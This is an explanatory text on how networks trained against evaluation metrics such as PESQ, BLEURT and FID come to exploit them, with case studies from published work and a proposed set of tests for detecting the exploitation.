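Speech enhancement removes background noise from recordings. Its most common metric, PESQ, compares the result with clean speech and predicts how people would rate it. PESQ is a hand-written algorithm, not a neural network, but gradients can pass through a slightly modified version. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker et al., 2024) trained one network on that version and an identical network on squared error.

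The table compares them on six metrics. POLQA is PESQ's official successor. SI-SDR measures the ratio of signal to distortion, ESTOI estimates intelligibility, and DNSMOS is a neural network that rates speech without a clean reference recording. The last column gives a speech recogniser's error rate, the only metric for which lower is better.

| Recordings | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | ESTOI | DNSMOS | Word errors |
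|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The network trained on PESQ would have counted as state of the art if judged by PESQ alone. In a blind listening test, ten audio experts gave it the lowest ratings, below the noisy input, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. POLQA, SI-SDR and DNSMOS all detected the damage, but ESTOI was better than for the noisy input, and word errors barely changed. These last two results may well be accurate, since speech can be unpleasant and still intelligible, and a held-out metric can only detect faults in the quality it measures.

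The researchers also trained a network to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible. It learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. They then reproduced the trick by hand, replacing the first value of every noisy recording with 666 and changing nothing else. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

The click, a single huge value at the start of the noisy recording, works because PESQ first adjusts both recordings to the same level. The click makes the estimated level of the noisy recording far too high, so PESQ greatly underestimates the noise. PESQ does not measure the click itself because it multiplies the first value by zero when it divides the recording into short windows. Estimating the level from the 85th percentile of the squared values, instead of their sum, stopped the click from working and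 hardly changed PESQ's ordinary scores. It did not remove the weakness that makes the high-pitched artifacts effective.

### One translation for many sentences

BLEURT is a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, fine-tuned translation models on BLEURT and five other metrics, one at a time. For each sentence $x$, the model proposed 12 candidate translations $\hat y$, and training minimised their expected error:

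$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_{\hat y}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y)$$

Here $y$ is the reference translation, and $\Delta$ is the error according to the metric. Training makes the better-scoring candidates more likely. Like the reinforcement learning used on image generators, it needs only the candidates' scores.

For English to German, BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, fell to zero. The model had begun to translate unrelated sentences as a German hotel review praising the location and staff. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. One of them scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was just "123". The original training data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT scored them highly because it was trained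 on related data.

Counting repeated sentences would have exposed the collapse without a second metric. The entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, was 6.58 bits, which corresponds to about 96 equally common sentences. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences.

A training score that keeps improving for unusually long can be a warning sign of exploitation. When the researchers trained with BLEURT, the score peaked after 5,750 steps for English to German and 3,500 for English to Chinese, the two cases they single out for a severe drop in the other metrics. In the other four language directions, it peaked after 100 to 1,400 steps. The researchers kept the version of each model with the highest training score, which can select the version that exploits the metric most.

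Metrics built on the same pretrained network tended to agree. BLEURT and BERTScore both use BERT, but BERTScore fell below zero when the German model collapsed, perhaps because it compares individual words while BLEURT rates the whole sentence. A metric that shares a pretrained network with another is less independent but can still be useful. Training on the two metrics together also prevented the repetition. Yan and colleagues warn that agreement between all the metrics would still not prove them robust, since they may share an undiscovered defect.

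### When FID becomes the loss

Until recently, FID was hard to use as a loss because it needs tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in a training batch. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running averages of the feature statistics. After each batch, the estimated mean becomes

$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

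with $\beta=0.999$, and the statistics for the covariance follow the same rule. Gradients pass only through the current batch of 1,024 images.

This method reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet with a one-step generator. Real photographs from the validation set have an FID of 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were. FID can no longer measure realism in that range.

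Yang and colleagues therefore also compute the distance with other networks. They divide each distance by the one for real validation photographs, so a ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as real ones. The table shows results for a small generator trained on different distances. MAE is a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. None of these runs used ConvNeXt, DINOv2 or CLIP in training.

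| Trained on the distance in | FID | ConvNeXt ratio | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original generator) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 10.84 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception reduced FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. The images improved, but models trained on newer networks produced better-structured objects, even though their FID was higher than the original generator's. A designer who relied on FID would have rejected those models.

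ConvNeXt also stopped being a useful metric in the last run, although it was not used in training. Its ratio of 0.85 would mean that the generated images were closer to the training set than real photographs are. This version of ConvNeXt was trained to classify ImageNet, as was Inception, which was part of the loss. DINOv2 and CLIP still clearly separated the generated images from real ones. DINOv2 is probably the more independent check, because CLIP was trained similarly to SigLIP 2, which was also part of the loss.

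In a stress test, the researchers optimised Inception-based scores at 100 times the normal learning rate. FID was 2.09, still better than the original 3.31, but the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. The average ratio over six networks rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

Exploitation can also begin partway through a run. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed another generator trained on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. To counter this, *AdvFD* adds a trainable network that, like a discriminator, adjusts its features to increase the distance between real and generated images. This network has its own shortcut, because doubling all its features quadruples the distance. *AdvFD* blocks it by rescaling the features so that real images always have the same mean and covariance.

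With a loss built on Inception, MAE and SigLIP, the remedy lowered the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP from 8.45 to 6.03. Adding an ordinary patch discriminator instead improved FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but worsened the average ratio to 8.90. A form of guidance based on distillation worsened FID to 1.77 but improved the average ratio to 6.75. The choice between the discriminator and the guidance would therefore depend entirely on which metric was used.

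### A test routine

The routine below combines methods from these studies and those described earlier. It is not an established standard, and some of its tests have only indirect support.

| Test | When to run it | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judges | At regular checkpoints | Real held-out images |
| Faint noise or compression | At regular checkpoints | A generator trained without the loss network |
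| Attack on the loss network | At regular checkpoints | Earlier checkpoints, under the same limits |
| Frequency spectra | At regular checkpoints | Real images and the same control generator |
| Blind human comparison | Before choosing a model | Another model with a similar training score |

### Choosing the judges

It is best to choose at least two judges before training that differ in architecture, training data and training task. Scoring held-out real images as well shows whether a judge still works, because one that rates generated images above real ones can no longer measure realism. The final judge should not be used to choose the checkpoint, because picking the best-scoring of many checkpoints favours those that the judge overrates.

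If a judge's score worsens as the loss improves, one of the two is misleading, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, when Yang and colleagues trained on MAE, FID worsened even though the objects looked better. Even if both the score and the loss improve, an exploit may be the cause.

Neural judges can also be poor at detecting the relevant faults. MANIQA and DeQA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to help compare perceptual losses, scored 0.39 and 0.51 on Hong and colleagues' test for structural artifacts, no better than guessing. The structural artifacts include duplicated limbs, which are a different kind of fault from checkerboards in an enlarged photograph, so these scores don't invalidate the comparison of losses. But they are a good reason to test a judge on the relevant kind of fault before using it. With 100 pairs, guessing has a standard error of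 five percentage points, so a judge that is right 65% of the time would be clearly better than guessing.

### Adding noise or compression

Faint noise exposed CycleGAN's hidden codes, and the same idea can test any loss network that scores images or sound. Let $\hat y$ be an output of the generator, $\hat y_0$ an output of a control generator trained without the loss network, and $n$ faint noise. Then compute

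$$R=\frac{\mathbb E\,|s(\hat y+n)-s(\hat y)|}{\mathbb E\,|s(\hat y_0+n)-s(\hat y_0)|}.$$

A value well above 1 means the score depends on unusually fragile details. The control is necessary because some loss networks respond strongly to noise in any image. The test can use mild JPEG compression instead of noise. The PESQ click is an extreme case, since restoring a single value in each recording lowers the average score from 3.46 back to 1.97.

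A high $R$ does not prove exploitation, because noise and compression also damage real fine detail such as hair. Fragile exploits are less likely when $R$ is low, but other exploits can survive faint noise, including oversaturated colours and patterns learned by a generator that trained with the same kind of noise.

The comparison also needs identical image processing. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that image libraries resize pictures differently, and that such details can change FID greatly. A difference in software could therefore be mistaken for the effect of the noise.

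### Attacking from the generator's outputs

An attack can estimate how much the generator could still gain from small changes to its outputs. At checkpoint $t$, take the outputs $\hat y_t$ and search for the change $\delta$ that improves the score most:

$$A_t=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}s(\hat y_t+\delta)-s(\hat y_t)\Big]$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps have to be the same at every checkpoint. With a discriminator, every checkpoint should be tested against the same saved copy, or changes in the discriminator will affect the result.

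de Oliveira and colleagues ran a similar attack with no size limit. They took six noisy recordings and adjusted the individual values for 25,000 steps to raise the differentiable version of PESQ. Its average score rose from 1.89 to 4.40, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, the official PESQ score eventually began to fall as well, so the attack was also exploiting differences between the two versions of PESQ.

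A successful attack shows that the loss can be exploited, not that the generator has exploited it. The threat is more realistic if one pattern works on every output, because a generator could learn to add that pattern to all of them. Gao and colleagues found such a pattern by freezing a generator and optimising a single layer of noise to add to all its images. The noise improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although it was clearly visible.

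$A_t$ can fall during training because the generator has moved to images where the score is flatter, or because it is already using the exploits that the attack would have found. Searching for the small change that lowers the score most can help distinguish these cases. If an output's score depends on a finely tuned pattern, small changes can lower it much more than they can raise it. Kim and Sim's reward sharpness measures this possible drop. Using several attack steps is safer than using one, because the gradient is close to zero at a peak and a single step may miss the drop beyond it.

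### Inspecting frequency spectra

A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequencies. Averaging the power at each frequency over many images can reveal a regular pattern that is too faint to see in any one of them. For example, a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels might contain a checkerboard one brightness level high, hidden in random detail with a standard deviation of five levels. All the checkerboard's power falls at one frequency, while the power of the random detail is spread over 65,536. At that one frequency, the checkerboard has about $65{,}536/25\approx2{,}600$ times the expected power of the detail.

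The signals in CycleGAN's maps and the noise pattern that lowered FID both had high spatial frequencies, so an image's spectrum has a good chance of revealing exploits like these. For sound, a spectrogram shows how the frequencies change over time and can reveal high-pitched artifacts and clicks.

An unusual peak in the spectrum may come from the generator's upsampling layers rather than the loss, so the control generator should have the same architecture as the one being tested. A normal spectrum does not rule out exploitation. An anatomical error such as a third arm would barely change the spectrum, and a signal that varies from image to image may be hard to distinguish from natural texture.

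### Asking people

Human ratings are the most direct test of visible or audible quality. Yang and colleagues ran a human study partly to check whether they had only found a broader metric that could still be exploited. In it, 17 people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids, each grid showing nine images of the same ImageNet class. The interface hid the models' names and randomised which grid appeared on the left. In all three model families tested, voters preferred the newly trained generators to the originals, but they preferred real photographs to even the best generator.

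Human comparisons are most informative between models with similar training scores. If people clearly prefer one model, more of the other's score probably comes from the loss network's errors. Detecting small differences takes many votes. A 55% preference is two standard errors from an even split after 400 independent votes, and votes from the same person are not fully independent.

Human raters have biases too, and a reward model trained on human choices may have learned some of them, such as a liking for vivid colours. Raters also cannot detect a code designed to be invisible. If they see only nine images at a time, they see too few to establish that a generator produces too little variety or copies its training set.
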